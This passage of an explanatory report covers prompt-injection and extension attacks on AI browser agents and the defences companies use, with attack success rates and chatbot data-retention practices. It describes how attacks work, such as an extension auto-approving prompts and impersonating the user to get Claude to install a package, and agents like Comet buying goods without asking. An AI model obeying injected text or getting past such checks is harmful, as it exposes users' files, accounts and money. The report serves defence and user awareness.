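
LayerX found a flaw in Claude in Chrome that let any other extension give Claude instructions, as IANS's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports. The other extension needed no special permissions, so even a user who read the permission requests carefully would have seen nothing suspicious. An attacker could use the flaw to extract files and emails, change what Claude's interface displayed and erase the evidence. Claude in Chrome has more than seven million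 downloads, according to the newsletter article *open sesame*.

VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* reports that Anthropic's first patch was incomplete. The patch left in place the part of the extension that received outside messages and added checks mainly to Claude's standard mode. The researcher said an attacker could switch Claude to a mode with more privileges and run the same commands without clearly asking the user.

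Other weaknesses are part of a product's design. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes an attack through Dispatch, a feature that let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop is an agent that can run commands on their computer. Dispatch accepted tasks from any logged-in session on Claude's website, so an extension that could control the website could send them too.

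In Weizman's test, the extension sent four prepared prompts and automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons, so they gave no protection. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar software package, but did so after the extension sent a reassuring message posing as the user. The package only opened the calculator, but a criminal could have chosen a harmful one.

The extension and Claude Desktop didn't have to be on the same computer. If someone used the same Claude account at home and at work, an extension on the home computer could run commands on the work laptop.

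Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but Weizman described the flaw as still exploitable when he published on 4 November. He says the same attack works on two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions. All three treat commands from a logged-in session as the user's own, but a malicious extension can act within that session.

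### Extensions that copy chats without exploiting a flaw

An extension can copy chats even if the browser has no security flaw and no built-in AI. When the woman has a chatbot's website open to her conversation about the lump, any extension with permission to read that page can copy her question and the reply. It copies the text displayed on the page, as a tracking script can, so encryption and a host's promise of zero data retention don't prevent it.

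Criminals have used this method on a large scale. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports several cases from December 2025. In one, the security company Koi Security found a Chrome extension with more than six million users that collected every prompt and reply from ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

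This is stronger evidence that chats were actually copied than most of the open databases provide. Well under six million people may have been affected, since some users of the extension may never have opened a chatbot. The figure also doesn't show what anyone did with the conversations.

Checking an extension before installing it offers limited protection, because it can change afterwards. Koi also described a group called ShadyPanda, which uploaded legitimate extensions to browser stores over seven years, built up trust and a following, and then released malicious updates. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with these extensions when they first appeared, and their good ratings would have been genuine.

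An honest developer's extension can become dangerous too. Unit 42 has seen criminals hijack or buy legitimate extensions and send malicious versions to people who had already installed them. Stores often remove malicious extensions quickly, but many people may have installed them by then.

Trent advises users to remove any extensions they haven't checked. Removing them also reduces the number of developers whose later updates users have to trust, but it can't retrieve chats that an extension has already copied.

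## Protections that AI browsers can switch on for everyone

Removing a suspicious extension doesn't fix the weakness in the browser agent itself, which has to read strangers' text to do its job. The company that makes the browser has more options than the user. In the invoice job, a stranger sent an email telling the agent to send a bank statement to an "accountant". The company could train the model to ignore that request, scan the email before the model acts on it, or check the agent's next step before the browser carries it out. It could also block the agent from certain websites or make it ask the user before it sends anything.

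Some protections work by default for every user, without requiring them to change a setting or have special knowledge. Others run automatically but still depend on the user making a good decision at the right moment.

### Training the model to ignore injected text

Developers can show a model many attacks during training and reward it for continuing with the user's task. To do this well, they need many effective attacks. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained another AI model to act as the attacker. The attacker tries an attack in a simulation, sees how the agent would respond, then revises it and tries again. It found some methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and it could lead an agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps.

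OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of this training for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it was. However, OpenAI used the same kind of automated attacker to train and test the model, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

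Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of attacks aimed specifically at browser agents. The test used 110 simulated situations, each containing an attack by professional testers. The agent always encountered the attack, and a program checked whether it did what the attacker wanted. With Anthropic's other protections against prompt injection switched off, 29 of 1,100 attempts (ten per situation) succeeded, or 2.64%.

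Training seems to explain much of the improvement between models. In Anthropic's July test of Claude Opus 5, which used 129 situations, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attacker and attempts | Model without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Automated attacker combining known methods, 100 attempts per situation | 8.0% | 1.4% |
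| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts per situation | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same as for Opus 4.8 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, built against an older model, 10 attempts per situation | 2.64% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker, average per request | 0.21% | No figure |

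The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. They don't show a steady trend for Anthropic either. Opus 4.8 looks worse than the older Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic published figures in 2025, but the later test used different attacks.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser test are due to another safeguard, which hands certain requests to an older model. Anthropic runs these filters to prevent misuse in cyberattacks and biology. They handed over about 16% of the attempts in the test, and those produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts an older model handled, compared with less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. A user who chooses the newest model because it resists attacks better may therefore get an older one for part of the job.

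For Google's models, the best recent figure comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It uses 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, in 37 scenarios including coding, using software tools and operating a computer. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Most other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate rose to 4.1% when it operated a computer by clicking and typing, the part of the benchmark most like using a browser.

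Anthropic published this comparison and helped to develop the benchmark, so it isn't neutral. But it tested its own models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had theirs switched on. Google's own documents included less data to compare. According to VentureBeat, the one for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates.

When training works, it causes the user little inconvenience because the agent ignores the attack and finishes the task. But an overly cautious model may also ignore instructions it needs to follow, such as an instruction on a sign-up form to enter a code from the user's email.

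### Scanning pages and checking actions

Developers can also add separate programs around the model. Anthropic uses filters, called probes, that check a page or email before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Another program then checks what the agent is about to do and blocks actions that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

The invoice attack would succeed only if the filter missed the stranger's note and the check on actions let the agent send a bank statement to an unknown address. An attacker can reword the note to get past the filter, but the check could still stop the agent from sending the statement.

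With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, nor did any of the July attacks on Opus 5. Auto mode made an even larger difference to Opus 4.8. Attackers had fooled that model in nearly a third of attempts without it, but only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded with it on. A weak model with good safeguards can therefore do better in such a test than a strong model without them.

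The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest rate consistent with zero successes by dividing three by the number of trials, which gives about 0.27% here. But the attempts covered only 110 situations, and ten attempts in one situation provide less information than one attempt in each of ten situations. If each situation counts as one trial, attacks might be able to succeed in as many as 2.7% of situations.

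The testers built their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then reused those attacks on the newer models, and nobody rewrote them to get past auto mode. The results are good evidence that auto mode stops attacks like these, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it first.

In its tests of coding agents, Anthropic tried a filter against a more determined attacker. Gray Swan trained an AI attacker on the same 40 scenarios it would later face, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The filter reduced the attacks' success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. With the filter on, at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The filter couldn't stop this attacker by itself, although real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task, and most people don't use coding agents.

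Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model in Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each action the agent proposes with the user's request and can reject it. The critic sees a description of the action but not the raw web page, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly, as they can reach the model that reads the page.

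In the invoice job, the critic should flag an attempt to send a bank statement, because that has nothing to do with paying a bill. It would have much more trouble with an email that only changes the account number on the invoice, because the agent would still propose paying the right amount for the right invoice. Checks of this kind are better at catching actions that don't belong to the task than false details in actions that do.

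Zenity got past Atlas's filters in a similar way, by disguising its tasks as steps in the newsletter sign-up.

These protections make users wait longer and raise false alarms. A filter might flag an article about prompt injection because it quotes an attack, and an action check might block an unusual payment that the user wants. Anthropic's browser results count only successful attacks, so a product that blocked everything would also score zero, and the results don't show how often auto mode interrupts harmless tasks.

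### How small risks add up

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but a browser agent may read many hostile pages over time. If each one succeeds with probability p, the agent resists a single page with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, it resists all of n pages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 1% and n = 100, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of resisting attack on all 100 pages, so the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. The table also applies the formula to Astra's failure rate and to Fable 5.1's without extra safeguards.

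| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.64% | 23% | 93% | Almost 100% |

Here n is the number of hostile pages the agent reads, not the total number of pages. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about eight in every million public pages. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 random pages a day would come across such a page about once every three and a half years, and most of those instructions would be harmless. The calculation matters more for email, because an attacker can keep sending messages to the same person.

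An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing any particular victim, as Anthropic points out. At a success rate of 0.21%, these emails would fool an average of about two in every thousand agents that read them. But since many people use the same model, one email may fool a large share of the agents while another fools none.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier results don't help predict later ones. In practice, a model that resists an email once will often resist it again for the same reason. In Anthropic's browser test, all 29 successes came from ten of the 110 situations. If they had been spread at random, about 26 situations would have had at least one. This suggests that a few of the attacks worked repeatedly and most never did.

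In older tests, too, repeated attacks succeeded less often than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder, Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, although the formula predicts almost 100%.

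The formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who repeats similar attacks, but it can understate the danger from someone who learns from each failure, because their chance of success rises with every attempt. In the SOPBench tests, success rates rose sharply when a model kept rewriting the attacks. An attacker who wants one person's email account needs to succeed only once, and can practise beforehand on their own account in the same browser.

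### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *The attacker moves second*, a study by researchers from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, instead of reusing a fixed list. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

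The title describes the attacker's advantage. A company has to release its defence first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A fixed set of attacks tests only whether the defence stops known methods. The study doesn't show that the safeguards in current browsers would fail as badly, since it tested earlier defences and gave the attackers plenty of time and computing power. But it gives good reason to distrust a low attack success rate when nobody has tried to adapt the attack to the defence.

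Anthropic's results support this. Opus 5 failed in 2.68% of attempts against Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker on the 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and Opus 5 failed against it in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers the new test much harsher than real conditions but plans to use it as its main coding test.

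A milder version of this happened with the benchmark that Anthropic uses to compare companies. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and that chance had risen to 4.8%.

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Nolan reports. OpenAI still expects to reduce the risk by finding new attacks quickly and training its models to resist them. In the post itself, OpenAI says its goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

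Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Until those exist, he doubts that the benefits are worth the risk for everyday users. OpenAI's failure rate has since fallen sharply, which weakens his case a little but doesn't refute it, because the remaining failures still let a stranger use the agent's full access to the user's accounts.

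### Limits on where the agent can read and act

A browser can also limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it. Google's system for Chrome, Agent Origin Sets, divides websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. A separate check tests whether a new site is relevant to the user's task before the browser adds it to either group. Like the critic, this check doesn't receive the content of untrusted pages.

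For the invoice job, the agent would need only the webmail site and the bank. If the stranger's email contained an instruction to enter the bank balance on another website, the browser should refuse because the job doesn't require that site. The same limit should have stopped Zenity's attack on Atlas, where the agent opened WhatsApp during a newsletter sign-up.

But it would not necessarily stop the agent from emailing the bank statement to the "accountant", because the agent has permission to use the mailbox, which can send data to anyone. Limits on websites work best when a site can do only one thing. SOPGuard, which tracks where each piece of text came from, differs in this respect.

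A browser also has to identify who wrote each part of a page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that Chrome's agent hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. However, many outside companies use scripts instead of frames. The website loads these scripts, which write text directly into the main page. The browser treats that text as the website's own, so Chrome's check doesn't hide it.

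Iqbal examined 1,270 real web pages and recorded which script had created or changed each part. By this measure, the browser wrongly credited 58.7% of outside companies' content to the website itself. Blocking all outside content isn't realistic, because it includes booking forms, payment boxes and other things people need.

Iqbal built a system called INTACT that shows the model one element of a page at a time, such as a single button, link or paragraph. The model never sees an advert's text while it decides what to do with the payment button, so the advert can't influence that decision. A separate program then allows only the actions that the element supports. For example, a paragraph can't send a message, so its text can't make the agent send one from there. The system asks the user before the agent acts on an outside company's content.

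In tests on 1,091 real web pages with attacks added, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. Those that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's approval. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower, although Iqbal expects that running the steps in parallel would remove most of the delay.

INTACT does not cover attacks that span several pages, as many of Zenity's did. It also treats everything the website itself delivers as trusted. A Reddit comment or an email reaches the browser from Reddit or the webmail provider, so INTACT would probably not label it as a stranger's text, though showing the elements separately should still limit what such text can do.

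### Blocked sites and browsing while logged out

A simpler protection is to block whole categories of websites. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it stopped Claude from using sites in high-risk categories such as financial services. A fixed block doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so text on a page can't override it.

The agent can no longer complete tasks that involve those sites. With banking blocked, it could still find the invoice and read out the account number, but the user would have to make the payment herself. That takes a minute or two and lets her compare the account number with an earlier bill, so the block is probably worthwhile for most people.

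Blocking bank websites still leaves other ways to lose money or control of an account. The user's mailbox contains password-reset messages, and many shops store card details. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. This didn't involve a bank website, and a list of blocked sites can't include every new fake shop.

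A company can close some of these gaps by blocking single actions, but it has to block every route to each action. Zenity got around Atlas's purchase limit by going through Amazon's own assistant.

Logged-out browsing, which Atlas offered, removes the agent's access to the user's accounts. If a hostile page contained an instruction to open the user's mailbox, the agent would find only a sign-in screen. This protection works even if the browser doesn't recognise the attack, and it removes one part of the lethal trifecta, access to private data.

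Logged-out mode doesn't protect anything the user types into the request. Comet pasted users' medical details into shops' search boxes, and an agent doesn't need a logged-in session to do that. The larger drawback is that a logged-out agent can't do the invoice job, though it can compare laptop prices or plan a route. The mode was also optional in Atlas, so it protected only the people who selected it. A browser could make it the default and ask users to let the agent into one account at a time, which would limit the damage from a single hostile page.

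### Asking the user before a payment or message

Many products ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to undo. Nolan reports that Atlas's Watch mode required users to confirm payments and messages. According to Google's 2025 post, Chrome's agent has to ask before it completes a purchase, sends a message, signs in with a saved password or opens a site that handles banking or medical information.

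Asking the user to confirm could stop the invoice attack. A user who sees that the agent is about to email her bank statement to a stranger will almost certainly refuse. But this only works if she reads the question and it accurately describes what the agent will do.

Research on other permission requests suggests that people often don't read them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) examined the permission lists that Android phones used to show before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. In the accompanying online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

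People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown to real users. Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about a website's encryption certificate, while Firefox users continued past about a third of similar ones. In both browsers, people continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. The design of a warning and the danger it describes therefore seem to strongly affect whether people heed it.

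The closest evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. When Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent Claude Code in 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. This shows how a habit of approving can form, though it doesn't prove that people approve out of habit, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Someone who approves more than nine requests in ten has little reason to study the next one, and a malicious request may look much like the others.

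Anthropic responded by letting a program approve routine actions and block dangerous ones, so users see fewer questions. INTACT similarly reserves questions for the riskiest steps, such as actions on an outside company's content. SPIDES, which gives stronger protection than SOPGuard, showed users nearly two questions per completed task. At that rate, a person who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 questions and might soon stop reading them.

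The wording of confirmation questions matters as much as their number, as the vague plan in Zenity's Google Drive attack showed. A better question would name the exact action, the data and the recipient, such as "Send your May bank statement to this address?" The browser should take these details from the action itself, because if the agent writes the question, an attacker who controls the agent can also influence the wording.

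If an email has changed the account number on an invoice, even a precise question from the browser can ask the user to approve the correct amount to the wrong account. The user would notice only if they knew the correct number or if the browser pointed out that they had never paid that account before.

### What the main browsers do by default

The defaults differ between products, and the companies change them often. The table gives the most recent evidence for each main AI browser except Atlas, which OpenAI has discontinued.

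| AI browser | What works without a choice by the user | What depends on the user | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, when used through Claude Cowork | A filter scans content for injected instructions | Using auto mode, which also checks actions | September 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | A second model checks actions, and the browser limits which sites the agent can use | Answering questions before payments, messages and sensitive sites | December 2025 |
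| Comet | The browser blocks access to the computer's files, though Zenity got around this twice | Changing default settings that left some weaknesses | March to August 2026 |
| Copilot in Edge | The assistant doesn't type into pages | Closing private tabs, because it reads every open tab without asking | Early 2026 |
| Brave Leo | The assistant doesn't type into pages or read embedded pages from other sites | Deciding whether it may read other tabs | Early 2026 |
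| Firefox AI Mode | The assistant can't type into pages or read other tabs | Very little | Early 2026 |

The row for Gemini is based mainly on Google's description, but in early 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read embedded pages from other sites. Google may have applied its limits only when the agent was carrying out a task, not when it answered questions about a page, or may have introduced them gradually. Zenity's August attacks also reached developer tools through Edge, so Copilot may have gained abilities since the earlier tests.

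Firefox and Brave have the strongest protection in the table because their assistants can do the least, and neither could pay the invoice. Because Claude and Gemini could pay it, they need several safeguards at once, most of which rely on a model judging text or actions correctly.

Auto mode did best in Anthropic's browser tests, and Anthropic has made it the default in Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Claude Cowork, which is also meant for people who don't program, can still run without auto mode. Those people are less likely to know what it does or to look for it. Even people who know about a protective setting often don't change it, as Malki and colleagues found with the option to opt out of training.

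## Protections that keep stored chats private by default

A user who never changes the settings gets whatever protection the company has chosen. For the woman who asked about the lump, those defaults determine how long her chat is stored, who can read it and whether a stranger could find it. Each kind of leak has a safeguard that works without any action from her, but some of these safeguards are much stronger than others.

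### Closed databases and keys that stay off the phone

The simplest protection against an exposure like Chat & Ask AI's is a database that blocks every request until the developer writes a rule allowing it. Firebase's control panel already does this, but the developer must still loosen the rules safely. A safer default would be a ready-made rule that lets each user reach only their own records, because the app would work without exposing anyone else's chats.

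Firebase also offers App Check, which tests whether a request comes from the genuine app. This makes it harder for a stranger to sign up and query the database with their own program. Developers have to switch it on, and they still need sound access rules because a skilled attacker may get around it.

Google has chosen a more open default for Canvas, a tool that lets Gemini users build small apps. It provides storage for these apps in Firebase. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that an app's creator can see whatever people enter, and that anyone with the public link can view and edit the saved data. If someone built a symptom diary this way and sent the link to a support group, every member could read and change the others' entries.

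Developers can protect secret keys by keeping them on a server. The app sends the user's question to that server, which adds the key and passes the question to the model provider, so someone who unpacks the app won't find the key. Firebase AI Logic, a Google service for adding Gemini to apps, provides a ready-made version of this setup. Keeping the key on a server protects the developer's accounts and any chats stored in them, but the companies that handle each question can still read it.

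### Chat pages without outside trackers

A chatbot's website can't leak conversations to outside trackers if it doesn't load any. In the University of California, Davis audit of 20 chatbots, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run large advertising businesses themselves. Gemini sent the page title to Google's analytics service. DuckDuckGo doesn't track Duck.ai's users and removes their internet addresses before forwarding questions to model companies.

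Most other sites load many trackers. Bekos and colleagues found that a single prompt on a general chatbot set off an average of 540 requests to other computers, 118 of them to trackers. More than 70% of the tracker traffic went to Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta.

Sites that keep some tracking can still limit what it collects. *Tracking Conversations* recommends keeping users' words out of page titles and removing chat identifiers from the addresses that trackers report. The researchers also advise sites to keep tools that replay visits off signed-in chat pages, or at least to hide the conversation and account details from them. The chatbot Genspark put the user's full question into a request for a Google map, but its server could have looked up the location and sent Google only the coordinates.

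Only seven of the 20 chatbots had a private mode, but those modes show that the sites can work with far less tracking. The number of outside companies receiving any data fell from 47 to three in private mode, though part of the drop comes from testing fewer sites.

Free users may get weaker privacy defaults than paying users. The Keyword reports that OpenAI has switched on marketing cookies by default for free ChatGPT users in the United States, but not for Plus or Enterprise subscribers. These cookies share identifiers for advertising rather than the text of chats.

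### Shared links that stay out of search and expire

Companies can prevent a repeat of the 2025 exposures by adding the noindex tag to every shared chat. However, people can still copy the page, and some web archives may ignore the tag.

An expiry date on shared links would limit the damage further. If the woman's link stopped working after a week, her sister would have time to read the chat, but a stranger who found the link a year later couldn't open it. Dropbox, a file-storage service, lets paying customers set such dates. Chatbot companies tend to leave users to remove old links themselves. Google gives Gemini users a page for managing their public links, and xAI has a similar page where Grok users can remove theirs.

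### What the main chatbots keep

When a company deletes chats quickly, a thief who breaks in later can take fewer old conversations. Quick deletion would not have stopped the attackers who apparently copied requests as they arrived at a host.

The table compares the defaults for personal accounts. Its main sources are Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and a Microsoft help page.

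| Chatbot | Trains on ordinary chats | Keeps saved chats for | Keeps temporary chats for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | As long as the user leaves them there, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | 72 hours |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | As long as the user leaves them there, then up to 30 days | At least 30 days |
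| Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months | No such mode in the April 2026 audit |

The figure for Claude's temporary chats comes from TechYes' *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026), a copy of a news report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they don't train models on temporary chats.

Gemini and Copilot have the better default for old chats because they eventually delete them automatically. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years and never deleted anything still has all those conversations in her account. Many people want to keep old chats, but a company could ask them which ones to save and delete the rest.

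Each company also makes exceptions. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, with identifying details removed. When its software flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that the user has saved separately. If the woman had uploaded a scan that was in her file library, she would have to delete it there too.

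Opting out of training also has limits. OpenAI applies the choice only to new conversations. Microsoft may still use Copilot chats to improve its products in other ways, and for advertising and security. PolitiFact reports that Meta AI users can't opt out. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, xAI may train on Grok chats but lets users turn this off. xAI deletes Grok's private chats within 30 days.

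Google gives the most detailed account of human review. Its staff and outside contractors read a subset of Gemini chats to judge and improve the replies. Google separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors, but any name a user typed stays in the chat. Turning off Keep Activity stops the review used to improve replies, though people may still read chats for safety reasons. Google tells users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which would include much of what people ask chatbots about their health.

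The other companies also allow some human review. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that Meta uses both software and people to review conversations with its AI. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, says that people may read some Copilot chats, especially flagged ones, and that users can't opt out of safety review. OpenAI's retention guide says that OpenAI may keep temporary chats for safety, but doesn't say who may read them.

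### Encryption with a key the company doesn't have

Companies commonly encrypt stored chats, but they usually hold the key, so an employee or intruder with the right access can still read them. In a stronger design, the user's device encrypts each chat before the company stores it, and only the user's devices hold the key. Someone who stole the whole database couldn't read the chats, but might still see how many there were and when they took place.

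Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, stores saved conversations this way. The encryption protects saved chats but not the question a user is currently asking, which the model has to process in readable form. Users still have to trust Proton not to keep a second copy when its servers process the question. The encryption also makes recovery harder, since a company without the key can't simply restore the chats of someone who forgets their password.

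Running the model on the user's own computer avoids the problem. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp make this possible, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. But they take some skill to set up, and Ollama has a cloud mode that sends the text elsewhere.

### Models in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware protects the question while the model works on it. Engineers call it a trusted execution environment. The details vary, but a typical request goes like this:

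1. The server starts the model in a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts, so the people running the server can't read it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in that area. Any change to the software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the question so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.

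The phone does all this automatically, so the user doesn't need to understand it. Apple uses such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that its AI features can't handle on the device. Apple is extending the system to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, according to NVIDIA.

Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a similar system for running Gemini models. The system launched in November 2025 for a few features on Pixel phones. Google's reviewers can read some ordinary Gemini chats, so ordinary chats don't have the same protection.

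Meta comes closest to offering sealed hardware in a mass-market chatbot. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, built on the Private Processing system it already used in WhatsApp. Users have to choose this mode, so it isn't a default protection. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that Meta didn't separately state in its announcement whether it trains models on these chats, and that sealed servers can't protect replies once they reach the phone.

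Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is free of bugs like the one NEAR AI's intruder exploited. The hardware can also fail to protect chats. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who notes that researchers have published attacks on such chips, and that the manufacturer holds keys it could be forced to share. Even so, chats should be much harder to steal from a well-built sealed system than from an ordinary server, where any intruder with enough access can read them.

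### Why privacy promises need checking

A user can't see whether a company has deleted her chat. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, promised to delete all the data users had uploaded to it, after its coding tool Grok Build uploaded far more data than it needed. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Chief executive Elon Musk said that nothing would remain, but customers had no way to confirm this.

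A company can also change its terms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data storage for its most powerful models, even from customers with zero-retention agreements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A developer with such an agreement has to switch on storage to use these models directly from Anthropic. If the maker of a wrapper app does this and forgets to update the app's privacy page, users will still see a promise that is no longer true.

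Planting secrets, as Dragos did, can expose a broken promise without the company's cooperation. App developers could test their own hosts this way, as OpenRouter plans to do. But the test can't confirm that a company kept its promise, because the company could store prompts for years without anyone using the planted secrets.

In 2025, Google hired an outside security company, NCC Group, to review Private AI Compute. NCC Group studied the overall design and then checked selected parts in detail (*Google Private AI Compute Review*, 2025). For example, it examined crash reports, which matter because a crashing program can save the contents of its memory, including a user's question. It also examined the limits on what the servers can send out.

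The auditors reported faults that Google was still working on when The Hacker News (2025) covered the report. The auditors concluded that the system limits the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The system therefore protects users well against a dishonest employee but less well against a decision by Google.

An ordinary audit covers a system only as it was when the auditors examined it, so a company could pass an audit and start logging prompts the next day. Attestation can make an audit more useful by letting the user's phone check that the server is running the version the auditors approved.

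Outsiders can test websites more easily, by recording what the browser sends. But ChatGPT and Copilot both sent some analytics data through their own web addresses, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies then forward it.

App stores could check many apps before anyone installs them. A reviewer could create two accounts, save a chat in one and try to read it from the other. This would catch faults like Chat & Ask AI's, and software could run much of the test automatically. The stores would have to repeat it after updates, since developers can change database rules without releasing a new version. The privacy labels in Apple's and Google's stores currently rely largely on what developers declare. Since November 2025, Apple has also required apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI, and to get permission first. This disclosure doesn't show whether a wrapper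 app's own database is closed.

### The companies' reasons for keeping chats

Companies say they need stored chats to catch people who misuse their models. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works, and each may look harmless by itself. Anthropic says that, to limit the risk to privacy, its staff can't normally read the chats it stores under the new policy. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when its software flags possible harm, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

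This is a good argument for keeping chats for a short time, but it doesn't show how short that time should be. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, a tenth of OpenAI's maximum. The argument also doesn't justify training on chats or letting advertising scripts read them.

The law can also force a company to keep chats. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence in a lawsuit by The New York Times. OpenAI said it had to comply but was challenging the demand because it conflicted with the company's privacy standards. Such orders are another reason to store less, since a company has nothing to preserve if it never stores the chats.

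But missing records can hurt users too. Families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of people who had used ChatGPT, and some lawsuits rely on chat logs the families recovered. MacRumors (2026) points out that without those logs there would be far less evidence. Encryption with a key the user holds would keep the record under her control, but her family might not be able to open it after her death.

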